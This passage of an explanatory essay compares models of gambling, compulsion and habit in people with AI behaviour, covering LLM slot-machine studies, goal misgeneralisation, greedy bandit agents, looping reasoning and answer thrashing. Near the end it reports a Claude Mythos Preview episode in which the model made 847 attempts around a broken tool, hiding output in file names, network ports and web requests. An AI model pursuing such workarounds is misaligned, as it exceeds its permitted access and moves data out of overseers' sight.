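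No parameter differed between the groups at the usual 95% level. At a much looser 75% level, the cocaine users learned more slowly from reward than the gamblers, and the gamblers were less inclined than the comparison group to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome. That would make the gamblers more flexible, the opposite of what one would expect from compulsive gamblers.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In the second task, which shapes were good and which were bad kept changing, and the only feedback was a smiling or sad face. Pike and colleagues found that parameters that should match across tasks were mostly unrelated. Groups of 17 or 18 also give only rough estimates. Unequal learning from wins and losses is a plausible mechanism for problem gambling, but these studies don't establish it as a lasting trait of gamblers.

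### Explaining losses away

In *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007), Redish and colleagues proposed another reason why losses can have little effect. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, an agent unlearns the old value when reward stops. But an animal that has stopped pressing a lever for food often resumes quickly, so the old value must still exist. They therefore added a second process that sorts experience into situations. When reward stops, the agent may decide that it is in a new situation and learn a low value for that one, leaving the old value intact.

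Suppose a gambler has learned from early wins to value a machine at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Twenty losses in a row would normally lower that value to 0.12. But if the gambler decides after five losses that the machine has "gone cold", and learns a separate value for the cold machine, the value of the lucky machine stays at 0.59 and the other fifteen losses lower only the cold machine's value. Anything that suggests the luck has returned, such as a new day or a different seat, restores the value of 0.59.

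This is the sixth of Redish's ten vulnerabilities, the misclassification of situations, and it leads to a different prediction from unequal learning rates. With unequal rates, a long losing run slowly lowers the gambler's expectation, and changing machines should have no special effect. If the gambler has instead split the experience into two situations, a change of surroundings should immediately restore the urge to bet.

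In this account, an early big win also plays a role. In one group of people with gambling disorder, 26% remembered such a win, averaging $620, from the first time they gambled. But these memories may be selective, and *Nonhuman gamblers* mentions experiments that cast doubt on how strong the effect is.

Slot machines are also an awkward case for the theory, because they pay out irregularly from the start. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* discusses the finding that animals keep responding longer after rewards stop if the rewards had been intermittent. One explanation is that the animal can't easily tell the end of rewards from an ordinary gap between them, so it doesn't infer that it is in a new situation. Persistent gambling might then reflect a failure to notice a difference between situations, whereas in Redish's account the gambler infers a difference that doesn't exist.

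Beliefs about chance may determine which losses a gambler explains away. In one experiment, most participants became keener to play after a near miss, where the reels stop one place short of a win. They also expected the other colour after a run of red on a roulette-style wheel. Patients with damage to the insula showed neither effect. Suzuki and colleagues also found the gamblers' stronger response to positive errors in the insula, but the link between the two findings is untested.

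### Language models at the slot machine

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models gamble. In the latest version, prepared for NeurIPS 2026, they use "addiction-like" only to describe a pattern of behaviour and do not claim that a model feels craving.

Each model started with $100 and could bet or stop on every round. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so each bet lost 10% on average and the best choice was to stop immediately. In half the games the stake was fixed at $10, and in the others the model chose any amount from $5 to $100. The researchers also tested every combination of five additions to the prompt: an instruction to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint about a hidden pattern, the payout, and the odds. This gave 64 conditions, and each model played 50 games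 in each.

| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with variable bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Bet size alone explains part of this gap. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to lose $100, while one who can bet everything can lose it in a single bet. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large first bet.

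The measure of loss chasing, which means betting more to win back losses, has a similar weakness. After one loss, the share of their balance that the models bet rose by 58% with variable stakes and by 10% with fixed ones. But a player who loses $30 out of $100 and bets $30 again has raised this share by 43% without increasing the bet. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the measure as exposure to risk after a loss.

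The researchers then gave both groups the same cap to remove the difference in maximum stake. One group had to bet the cap every round, while the other could bet any amount up to it. Across three models, with all five additions in the prompt, the bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher with free choice at every cap from $10 to $70. At $70, the two GPT models often declined to play when the stake was fixed. Gemini gives a cleaner comparison because it played every game under both rules. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with the fixed stake and 62% with free choice, although its average bet was smaller when it could choose.

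A further experiment with LLaMA identified which freedom mattered. Each row below adds one freedom to the row above.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

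LLaMA's bankruptcy rate jumped when it could revise its stake after each result. Its average bet was then only about $31, less than half the fixed stake, so it went bankrupt mainly because it kept playing a game that loses money on average, rather than because it bet large amounts. The experiment doesn't show why it kept playing. Being able to bet less may make another round look affordable, or being asked how much to bet may distract the model from deciding whether to bet.

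### Targets that move

Prompting models to set a target had its clearest effect in a second task without the casino setting. Models could leave with their money or choose one of three investments of increasing risk, all of which lost money on average. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, the two models whose internal activity the researchers could inspect, each investment lost 10% on average. The safest had a 50% chance of returning 1.8 times the stake, and the riskiest had a 10% chance of returning nine times the stake.

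Setting a target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, whereas an instruction to maximise reward had no such effect. The increase was large in the four commercial models, small in LLaMA and negligible in Gemma. Models with a target also chose the riskiest investment more often.

Risky choices can be a sensible way to reach a target. A player with $100 who needs $180 succeeds half the time by staking everything on the 50% investment, but only about 12% of the time by betting $10 at a time, because every extra bet loses money on average. A model that takes risks after being told to set a target and follow it may therefore be doing what its prompt asks, and the fault is partly in the task.

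This doesn't explain why the models kept changing the target. In 25% to 37% of games, the model raised its target during play, counting only targets it had stated outright. The commercial models raised targets more often with the goal prompt, even when the researchers counted only increases that came after the balance had reached the old target and so removed a reason to stop.

### Steering the size of the bet

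Lee and colleagues also looked for an internal cause in LLaMA and Gemma. They averaged each model's internal activity over rounds when it bet unusually boldly for its balance and subtracted the average for cautious rounds. They then added the difference to the activity of six consecutive layers while the model decided.

Adding the direction raised Gemma's bets steadily, and by more than adding random directions of the same size did. In LLaMA, adding it had a larger effect than adding random directions at the strongest setting. Removing it cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. In Gemma, the direction's effect was greater after a loss than after a win.

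The researchers also trained a readout to predict bold betting from the models' activity. Pushing the activity along the readout's direction did not change the bets, so a signal that helps a monitor detect risky betting may not help developers reduce it.

The steering changes an internal state that affects bet size, but any model that bets must have such a state, even one that bets sensibly. The steering doesn't show whether the betting came from imitation, bad arithmetic or a learned habit. The evidence for a single gambling mechanism across tasks is also incomplete. Of ten predictions about how steering directions from one task would affect Gemma in the same or another task, seven came true, one short of the researchers' pass mark of eight.

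### Imitation, poor calculation or a learned rule

Language models learn from text that includes many stories of gamblers chasing losses. To test whether they copy such behaviour, the researchers put an example game in the prompt, with either a cautious player or a reckless one who raised the stakes. Among the commercial models, the choice of example made a clear difference in only one of six comparisons. Gemini with variable bets went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the reckless one, though an error in the examples made the reckless player look slightly too successful. The examples hardly affected LLaMA or Gemma. This is evidence against copying from the prompt, but it doesn't exclude habits absorbed from human text during training.

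Some of the models' explanations sound like a gambler's. Claude-3.5-Haiku wrote that three losses suggested "a potential cold streak", much as Redish's gambler assigns losses to a separate situation. This is a similarity in wording, and the researchers didn't test whether such reasoning caused the next bet.

Poor calculation explains more of the bankruptcies. When a prompt told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best, bankruptcy with variable bets fell from 32% to 2% in Gemini, from 15% to 0% in Gemma and from 82% to 47% in LLaMA. The fall may partly be due to the models following the advice to stop, rather than to the calculation. Stating only the odds and the payout helped much less. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that included both had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower.

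Other experiments also suggest that calculation affects how models choose between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that some models without step-by-step reasoning gave unstable answers about gambles, as if a larger possible loss made a bet more attractive, and attributes this to a failure to represent the task. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that reasoning models came closer to maximising expected payoff than conversational ones. It identifies training in mathematical reasoning as a likely cause.

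LLaMA's 47% is harder to explain this way, since the answer was already in the model's context. It fits a learned rule such as "keep playing while there is money and a choice of stake", which would also explain the jump when models could change their stake. If so, the rule came from training, because the models' weights did not change during the games. Nobody has shown that it came from unequal learning rates. To test that, researchers could give models several machines with unknown odds and fit α₊ and α₋ to their choices, as Suzuki and colleagues did with patients.

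The prompt also had a large effect. GPT-4.1-mini went bankrupt in 56% of games when it could choose its stake, with all five additions to the prompt and a $70 cap. It never went bankrupt with the bare prompt, whatever the cap. This differs from gambling disorder in people, which shorter instructions would be unlikely to remove.

### Newer models

All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and are small or low-cost versions. LLaMA has only 8 billion parameters and Gemma only 9 billion. Researchers do not appear to have repeated the slot-machine task with the strongest models of 2026, but simpler tests suggest that many newer models would do better. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two others accepted at most 10% of gambles that were worse on average than a sure option. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in the slot-machine study,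 accepted 53.6%.

Newer versions have not always been more cautious. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that when the alternative was a certain loss, GPT-4.1 gambled more than GPT-4o, which gambled more than GPT-4. The choices were also separate, so the study didn't test whether a model can stop after a series of losses.

A longer test gave worse results. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had frontier models bet on a full season of English football, with past results and match statistics to learn from. Every model lost money on average over five attempts. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and several models went broke in some attempts. The models had to place at least one bet on each matchday, but they could have kept almost all of their money by betting a penny each time. Grady and colleagues attribute the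 losses to strategies that failed to adapt and took too little account of errors in the models' own estimates.

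## Compulsion, habit and repeated checking

A compulsion is a repetitive act that someone feels driven to perform although it serves no useful purpose or conflicts with their larger aims, such as washing clean hands for the fortieth time in a day. Compulsions are best known from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), but they can also occur in binge eating and addiction. In the models of gambling, a person keeps betting because the next bet looks better than it is, but compulsions often persist without any such attraction.

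Several mechanisms could produce the same compulsive behaviour. A woman who keeps returning to the kitchen to check whether the stove is off may be acting out of habit, with reaching the front door triggering the walk back whatever she expects to find. She may be perseverating, which means repeating her last action regardless of its result. Or she may still be unsure about the stove. *Recent advances in understanding how compulsivity is related to behavioural addictions* (2025) adds difficulty switching to a new rule and difficulty holding back a prepared response, though the second is also common in impulsive behaviour.

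Checking under uncertainty can be sensible. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that she left the stove on, and that leaving it on would be as bad as making 10,000 trips to the kitchen. If the stove is on, each look has a 90% chance of revealing it. The first look is then worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 90 trips. If she sees nothing wrong, the chance falls to about 0.1%, and a second look is worth about 9 trips. After that, a third look would be worth only about 0.9 of a trip, less than the trip it takes, so she should leave. But if she doesn't trust what she saw and still puts the chance at 1%, every further look seems worth 90 trips. She plans correctly given that belief, but she never leaves because she doesn't update it when she sees that the stove is off.

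Suppose a woman keeps walking back to check that the gas is off. We could find out whether she does this out of uncertainty or habit by telling her that the gas company has cut off the supply. She should stop if she was unsure, but she will probably walk back anyway if checking has become a habit.

### The devaluation test

In the animal version of a devaluation test, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food worthless to it away from the lever, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If it did, even a rat that never plans could learn from the unwanted pellets to press less. Without food, only a rat that connects the lever with the food, and the food with its new value, has a reason to press less than a hungry rat does.

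In human studies, the experimenter can tell participants that an outcome has lost its value. *Impairments in reinforcement learning do not explain enhanced habit formation* (Lim, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019) analyses such a test in 70 people with cocaine use disorder and 55 people without it. On each of 96 trials, participants saw one of six animal pictures and learned whether the left or right button won points. In the next phase, each block of 12 trials began with a notice that some outcomes had become worthless, and participants had to withhold their response to the pictures that led to those outcomes. They got no feedback in this phase, so they could not relearn.

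The habit score is the rate of responding to worthless pictures minus the rate of responding to valuable ones. Someone who responds to 15% of the worthless pictures and 95% of the valuable ones scores −80 percentage points, while someone who ignores the notices scores 0. The cocaine users had scores closer to 0.

The difference in habit scores remained when Lim and colleagues took learning rate into account. Slower learning could otherwise have explained it, because the cocaine users had also learned more slowly in the first phase, and a person who never properly learned what each picture led to can't use a notice about outcomes. Whether someone was a cocaine user explained 12% of the variation in the scores. Adding the β of the softmax rule, which measures how strongly a person's choices followed learned values, raised this to 25%. Learning rate and perseveration explained no additional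 variation.

Lim and colleagues then fitted a model with separate planning and habit systems. Planning had less influence in the cocaine users than in the comparison group, while habit had about the same influence in both. So the cocaine users' habits may have prevailed because planning was too weak to override them, not because the habits were unusually strong. The test has other limits. Many of the cocaine users were also dependent on opiates, and points may have mattered less to them than to the comparison group. The task also partly measures how well people can stop themselves, because it requires them to hold back a practised response.

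### The two-step task

The two-step task measures the balance between planning and stored values without making any outcome worthless. In the usual version, each trial begins with a choice between two images. The left image leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and an orange screen 30% of the time, and the right image has the opposite odds. On either screen, the participant then chooses between two more images, and each image's chance of giving a small reward drifts over the session.

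The standard model gives each first choice a value that mixes a model-based and a model-free estimate:

Q = wQ_MB + (1 − w)Q_MF

The weight w is 1 for someone who only plans and 0 for someone who only uses stored values.

Suppose that every value starts at 0.5, that the learning rate is 0.5 and that a reward counts as 1. A participant picks the left image, lands on the orange screen against the odds, and wins. The value of the orange screen rises to 0.75. In a simple model-free account, the reward also strengthens the choice that preceded it, so Q_MF rises to 0.75 for the left image and stays at 0.5 for the right. A model-free chooser therefore picks left again. A model-based chooser asks which image is more likely to lead back to the orange screen:

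Q_MB(left) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q_MB(right) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-based chooser switches to the right image, even though the left one has just led to a win. With these numbers, a mixed chooser is more likely to switch than repeat only if w is above about 0.71. The table gives the chance of repeating the first choice after each kind of trial, with β = 5.

| Result of the last trial | Model-free (w = 0) | Mixed (w = 0.5) | Model-based (w = 1) |
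|---|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | 78% | 71% | 62% |
| Rare screen, reward | 78% | 59% | 38% |
| Usual screen, no reward | 22% | 29% | 38% |
| Rare screen, no reward | 22% | 41% | 62% |

The model-free chooser responds only to whether the trial was rewarded. For the model-based chooser, the effect of a reward reverses after a rare transition. Researchers measure planning by the size of that reversal. They have used the task with many psychiatric groups, including recently people with anorexia, as *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* (2025) describes.

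### Compulsive symptoms and weaker planning

In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) gave two online groups the task and questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms. They did not select participants by diagnosis. Among the 548 people in the first group, planning was 14% lower for each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms. Depression and anxiety were not reliably related to planning.

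Gillan and colleagues gave nine questionnaires to the second group, which had 1,413 people. They ran a factor analysis on all 209 questions to find groups of answers that tend to go together. This produced three factors, one of which they named "Compulsive Behavior and Intrusive Thought". Questions about OCD contributed most to this factor, followed by those about eating disorders and alcohol. The table gives the change in the planning measure for each standard deviation of symptoms.

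| Symptoms | Change in planning | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | −0.037 | Yes |
| Impulsivity | −0.034 | Yes |
| OCD | −0.026 | Yes |
| Alcohol addiction | −0.025 | Yes |
| Schizotypy (mild traits resembling schizophrenia) | −0.017 | No |
| Depression | −0.010 | No |
| Anxiety | −0.008 | No |
| Apathy | −0.001 | No |
| Social anxiety | +0.008 | No |
| "Compulsive Behavior and Intrusive Thought" | −0.046 | Yes |

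The compulsive symptom factor predicted weak planning better than any single questionnaire did, and each standard deviation increase in it was associated with a 17% reduction in planning. The other two factors, anxious depression and social withdrawal, did not predict weak planning on their own. This is good evidence that weak planning is related specifically to compulsive symptoms. Earlier studies had also found it in patients with social anxiety and schizophrenia, but many such patients have OCD symptoms, which may explain those findings.

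Model-free learning in the task was unrelated to any of the symptoms. This pattern resembles that of the cocaine users, who had weak planning but habits of ordinary strength. A shift from planning to stored values should have raised compulsive people's model-free scores as their planning scores fell, while more careless choices alone should have lowered both scores.

However, the model-free score is a poor measure of habit. Gillan and colleagues point out that in earlier work the planning score predicted whether people would fail a devaluation test, but the model-free score did not. The model-free score measures people's tendency to repeat a choice that was just rewarded, which is different from a habit built up over many repetitions. The study therefore supports a link between compulsive symptoms and weak planning, but provides little evidence about how strong compulsive people's habits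 are.

The result has held up in larger samples, though the effect is very small. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets with 4,990 participants and found the relation in each. The compulsive factor explained about 1.4% of the variation in planning that the other predictors left unexplained, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.12. The relation is therefore of little use for diagnosing an individual.

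Fox and colleagues also tested whether the choice of factor was lucky by factor-analysing different combinations of the questionnaires. Of the 7,665 alternative factors this produced, only eight predicted planning better than the original, and by negligible amounts. But the five datasets include the 1,413 people from the 2016 study, and Gillan was an author of both studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

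The relation does not always appear in patients. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) found no link between w and the severity of alcohol use disorder. But the study had fewer than a hundred patients, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Fox and colleagues found.

### Urges in daily life

A laboratory task with new images may not engage the compulsions that trouble people at home. There are two main theories of what drives these compulsions. In the first, a compulsion is an attempt to relieve a distressing thought, so a person washes to stop worrying about germs. That would make it goal-directed, even if it works badly. In the second, a cue triggers an urge to act, as in a habit, and the worry may even come afterwards as an explanation.

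In *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026), 179 people rated their experiences three times a day for six weeks. Each person tracked one compulsion, such as cleaning, binge eating or checking their phone. The time they spent on it rose and fell most closely with their urges (a standardised effect of 0.61), and much less closely with obsessive thoughts (0.21) or anxiety (0.15). Urges also weakly predicted more compulsive behaviour at the next rating five hours later, while obsessive thoughts and anxiety did not.

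Teckentrup and colleagues see these results as consistent with habit. But someone who washes to get relief will also feel an urge to wash, so a strong link with urges fits both theories. Ratings five hours apart would also miss relief that comes quickly. Teckentrup and colleagues cite a study in which OCD patients' urges fell within about a minute of a mental compulsion, soon enough to reinforce it. Of the 179 participants, 123 had no diagnosis, and compulsions were more closely linked to both anxiety and obsessive thoughts in the participants with diagnosed OCD.

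The participants' planning scores on a game version of the two-step task were unrelated to how much time they spent on their compulsions. Only 143 people had usable scores, but detecting an effect of the expected size would take hundreds.

### What else the two-step task could be measuring

A low planning score may come from a faulty model of the task rather than from a failure to plan. Teckentrup and colleagues cite work by Sharp, Dolan and Eldar from 2023, which proposes disrupted learning of how states follow one another as a marker of compulsivity. The worked trial illustrates how this could mislead researchers. Suppose that a participant always plans but overreacts to single events. After the left image leads to the orange screen once, the participant's estimate of how often it does so jumps from 30% to 58%. Because the images have opposite odds, the estimate for the right image falls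 from 70% to 42%. The values become

Q_MB(left) = 0.42 × 0.5 + 0.58 × 0.75 = 0.645

Q_MB(right) = 0.58 × 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.75 = 0.605

This participant repeats the left choice, as a model-free chooser would, even though w is 1. A fault of this kind could also help explain checking, because someone who is never sure that turning the key locks the door has a reason to try the handle again.

Repetition and exploration can also distort the estimate. In *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, Brands, Mathar and Peters (2025) found that the usual mixed model fitted two datasets better after they added a tendency to repeat earlier choices and a simple rule for exploring. A model without these terms can account for such choices only by changing its other parameters, possibly including w.

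Some people may not plan in the two-step task at all. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) tested patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe on this task and on Four-in-a-Row, a board game. The patients planned less well than other people in the board game. In the two-step task, neither they nor the comparison groups showed evidence of model-based planning, although all chose better than chance. The two-step task can therefore miss a planning deficit that is clear in the board game.

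*The choice-wide behavioral association study* (2026) reanalyzes Gillan's data by examining all sequences of up to four choices. Unlike the standard model, it doesn't assume that participants mix two kinds of learning, so it could reveal patterns that the model leaves out.

Measurement error makes the observed relation look weaker than it is, but probably doesn't hide a large one. In simulations for the alcohol study, the fitted w correlated at 0.82 with the true value. Gillan and colleagues put the reliability of self-reported OCD symptoms at 0.71. If these figures applied to the combined datasets, correcting for both would raise the correlation from about 0.12 to 0.17. The simulations leave out day-to-day changes in people, so the true correction may be larger. Even so, weak planning is probably one of several contributors to compulsion.

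### Moving a goal and devaluing it

Artificial agents can also persist in behaviour that no longer achieves anything. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains skilful but pursues something other than the intended goal. It happened because reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward in training.

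The agent resembles an animal running to where the food used to be, but moving a goal and devaluing it test different things. Moving the coin doesn't change its value, so this tests what the agent has learned to head for. A devaluation test leaves the coin in place but makes it worthless, to see whether the agent's behaviour depends on the coin's value. The table compares three things the agent might have learned. In the last test, a wall blocks the direct route, but a detour to the left still leads to the end, where the coin is.

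| What the agent learned | Coin moved | Coin at the end but known to be worthless | Direct route blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| To plan a route to the coin | Goes to the coin | Stops | Takes the detour |
| To plan a route to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Takes the detour |
| To run right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs into the wall |

Moving the coin separates an agent that seeks coins from the other two, but it doesn't show whether the agent that ran past the coin was planning. Devaluing the coin wouldn't show this either, because an agent that heads for the end of the level isn't pursuing the coin. The researchers would have to devalue the end of the level or block the route. Researchers can reasonably assume that a hungry rat's goal is food, but they have to establish a trained agent's goal before they can devalue it.

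They also need a way to tell the agent that the outcome has changed. The CoinRun agent receives only pictures of the game, so it can learn that coins have become worthless only through further training. A language model can read about the change in its prompt. The slot-machine experiment came close to such a test when its prompt included a warning that the game loses money, and LLaMA still often went bankrupt.

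### Computing one action and taking another

A language model can also work out the right action and then take a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Google's 2024 Gemma2 models. Over 50 steps, the models chose between buttons with unknown average rewards. To do well, they had to try unfamiliar buttons as well as press those that had already given rewards.

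The researchers asked the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, to use a standard method called the upper confidence bound. It scores each button by adding a bonus to its average reward so far, and the bonus is larger for buttons the player has tried less often. The player then presses the button with the highest score, so untried buttons come first. The model had to write out the method, calculate the scores and act on them.

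The agent identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). This is similar to the cocaine users' errors because the correct instruction was available but another response prevailed.

The competing response depended on outcomes, not just repetition, in the 27-billion-parameter model. Schmied and colleagues gave the models histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times, regardless of its reward. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, which is close to perseveration. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the button with the best reward so far.

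It also chose well when it had no unfamiliar buttons left. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, its results came close to those of the standard method. It could therefore act on what it had worked out, but a learned preference for familiar rewards seems to have overridden the computed choice when that choice meant trying something new. Unresolved uncertainty can't be the cause, since an agent driven to reduce uncertainty would have pressed the new button.

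Reinforcement learning reduced these faults. In the smallest model, it cut the share of choices that copied the most frequent button from 70% to 35% when the history contained few repetitions. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried button that a model pressed raised the share of buttons it explored from about 50% to 70%. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the copying came from the models' original training on text. If so, the copying is a stored response that reward did not create, so it doesn't count as a reward pathology.

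Newer models can have a different kind of gap between what they report and what they choose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) summarises an assessment by Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare. The model tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. It may describe its own choices inaccurately, as people often do, which would not require a conflict between two responses.

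### Reasoning that goes in circles

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, sometimes repeat the same text without end. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave several open models problems from a mathematics contest for school students. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

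Looping was most common at low temperature. Temperature is the inverse of β in the softmax rule, so at zero the model always picks the most probable token. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Since a perfect imitator would loop no more often than its teacher, Pipis and colleagues concluded that imperfect learning was a main cause of the looping.

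One explanation for why models repeat themselves uses a small maze. Five paths lead outward from the centre, and only one reaches the goal. In the training examples, the next move is along the correct path 70% of the time and back to the start 30%. A model that can't learn which path is correct divides the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Returning to the start is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable move. At zero temperature, the model always picks the most probable move, so it returns to the start every time.

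In general, if the easy move has probability p and the model can't distinguish between n alternatives for the hard move, each alternative has probability (1 − p)/n. The easy move is the most likely choice once n exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is about 2.3 in this example. Raising the temperature helps because the model then sometimes picks less probable moves. In the maze, the chance of returning to the start is 100% at a temperature of 0, 90% at 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. But the model still can't distinguish the right path from the others, so it wanders for longer than it should. The real models also mostly stopped looping at higher temperatures, but the imitators still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

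Pipis and colleagues call this preference for the easy step "risk aversion", although it need not involve any estimate of risk. In one contest problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how to form a two-letter word, while QwQ-32B made progress when it took over from the same point. The smaller model had probably not learned the correct next step well enough to compute it, so its repetition is closer to perseveration than to a stored response overriding a computed one. Each repeat also raises the probability the model assigns to the same text coming next.

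A second example looks more like checking. The model made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error. Restarting was sensible because the contradiction was unresolved. But each new attempt produced the same evidence, so the model learned nothing from it, like the woman who looks at the stove.

### Answer thrashing

Stored and computed answers conflict most clearly in what Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes training episodes in which the model's reasoning switched back and forth between two answers. In one geometry problem, the model repeatedly calculated an area of 24 but then wrote 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrected itself several times, and finally gave 48.

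The correct answer was 24, but the training data had the wrong label, so the model had earned more reward for answering 48. Anthropic traced the written answer to an internal feature that promotes the output "48". This feature was active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. This is stronger evidence for a stored response than the Gemma2 experiment provides, because it identifies the response inside the network as well as in the behaviour.

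Even so, this was not a habit that had outlived its reward, because 48 still earned more reward than 24 in training. An agent that only maximised reward would have written 48 without conflict. The designers wanted the true answer but rewarded a false one, so the original fault was in the task. To test for habit, developers could correct the label and give the model the same problem before any further training. The model would presumably still tend towards 48, because correcting the label doesn't change the weights.

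Anthropic later found that wrong labels were not the only cause of thrashing. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it occurred in about 0.01% of that model's training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. It also affected items such as variable names in code. Anthropic now suggests that any memorised sequence can cause it. When the sequence comes from ordinary text, a stored response still overrides a computed one, but this is not a reward pathology. The model usually recovered, though it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic did not observe such distressed-looking episodes in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and expects thrashing to be rare outside training.

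### Checks without a stopping point

Training could also reward checking directly. Suppose that a model's first answer is right 80% of the time and that each check corrects half of the remaining errors. Its success rate rises to 90% after one check, 95% after two and 97.5% after three. If training scores only the final answer, each check raises the expected reward, though by less than the one before, so the best policy is to keep checking until the length limit. With a penalty of 0.01 per check, the best policy would be to stop after the fourth check, which adds 0.0125, because the fifth would add only about 0.006.

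Group relative policy optimization makes the problem worse, because it reinforces every token of a successful answer equally, including checks that found nothing. If a model learned to check too much in this way, the fault would lie in its task, as it did for the boat that circled for bonuses. Such training is a plausible cause of overlong reasoning, but the loops in OpenThinker3 are not evidence for it, since that model learned by imitating another model's answers. Developers could test this explanation by training copies of one model with and without a penalty for each check, then comparing how often they recheck answers that are already correct.

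In tests on AI research tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes kept revising solutions that already worked and introduced errors late in the process. Anthropic does not identify the cause. A reward for checking is a less convincing explanation here, because a reward for the final result should discourage such revisions if similar cases occur in training.

Unresolved uncertainty better explains an episode with Claude Mythos Preview. Someone had asked the model a simple question, but the tool it needed to run commands returned no output. The model made 847 attempts to get around the problem. It tried to save the output as file names, send it through network ports and hide it in requests for web addresses. The model kept changing its method, so this was not perseveration, and no familiar response had displaced a better plan for getting the output. The question was still unanswered,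 and any new method might have worked.

The failure was in deciding when to stop. An agent that begins with no idea how often its attempts will succeed can use Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success on the next attempt after n failures as 1/(n + 2). That gives about 8% after ten failures and 0.1% after 846. The attempts differed, so this is only a rough guide, but a person would probably have reported a broken tool long before then. People also get tired and have other things to do, which gives them more reason to stop. A limit on attempts, or a reward for reporting that a tool is broken, could serve the same purpose for a model, though neither would correct a memorised 48.

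## Anhedonia: weak reward, slow learning or costly effort

An agent can also fail by stopping too early or never starting. Anhedonia is a loss of interest or pleasure in things a person used to enjoy. It is a central symptom of depression and also occurs in schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. In *A Computational View on the Nature of Reward and Value in Anhedonia*, Huys and Browning divide it into three parts: how much a person enjoys an event at the time, how much they look forward to it, and how much they will do to bring it about.

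The third part overlaps with apathy, which *From movement to motivation* (2024) defines as a loss of enthusiasm that often appears as low motivation to pursue goals. Someone with apathy alone would stay at home but enjoy a party if friends held it in the living room, whereas someone who had lost only the capacity for pleasure might go out to a party and be bored.

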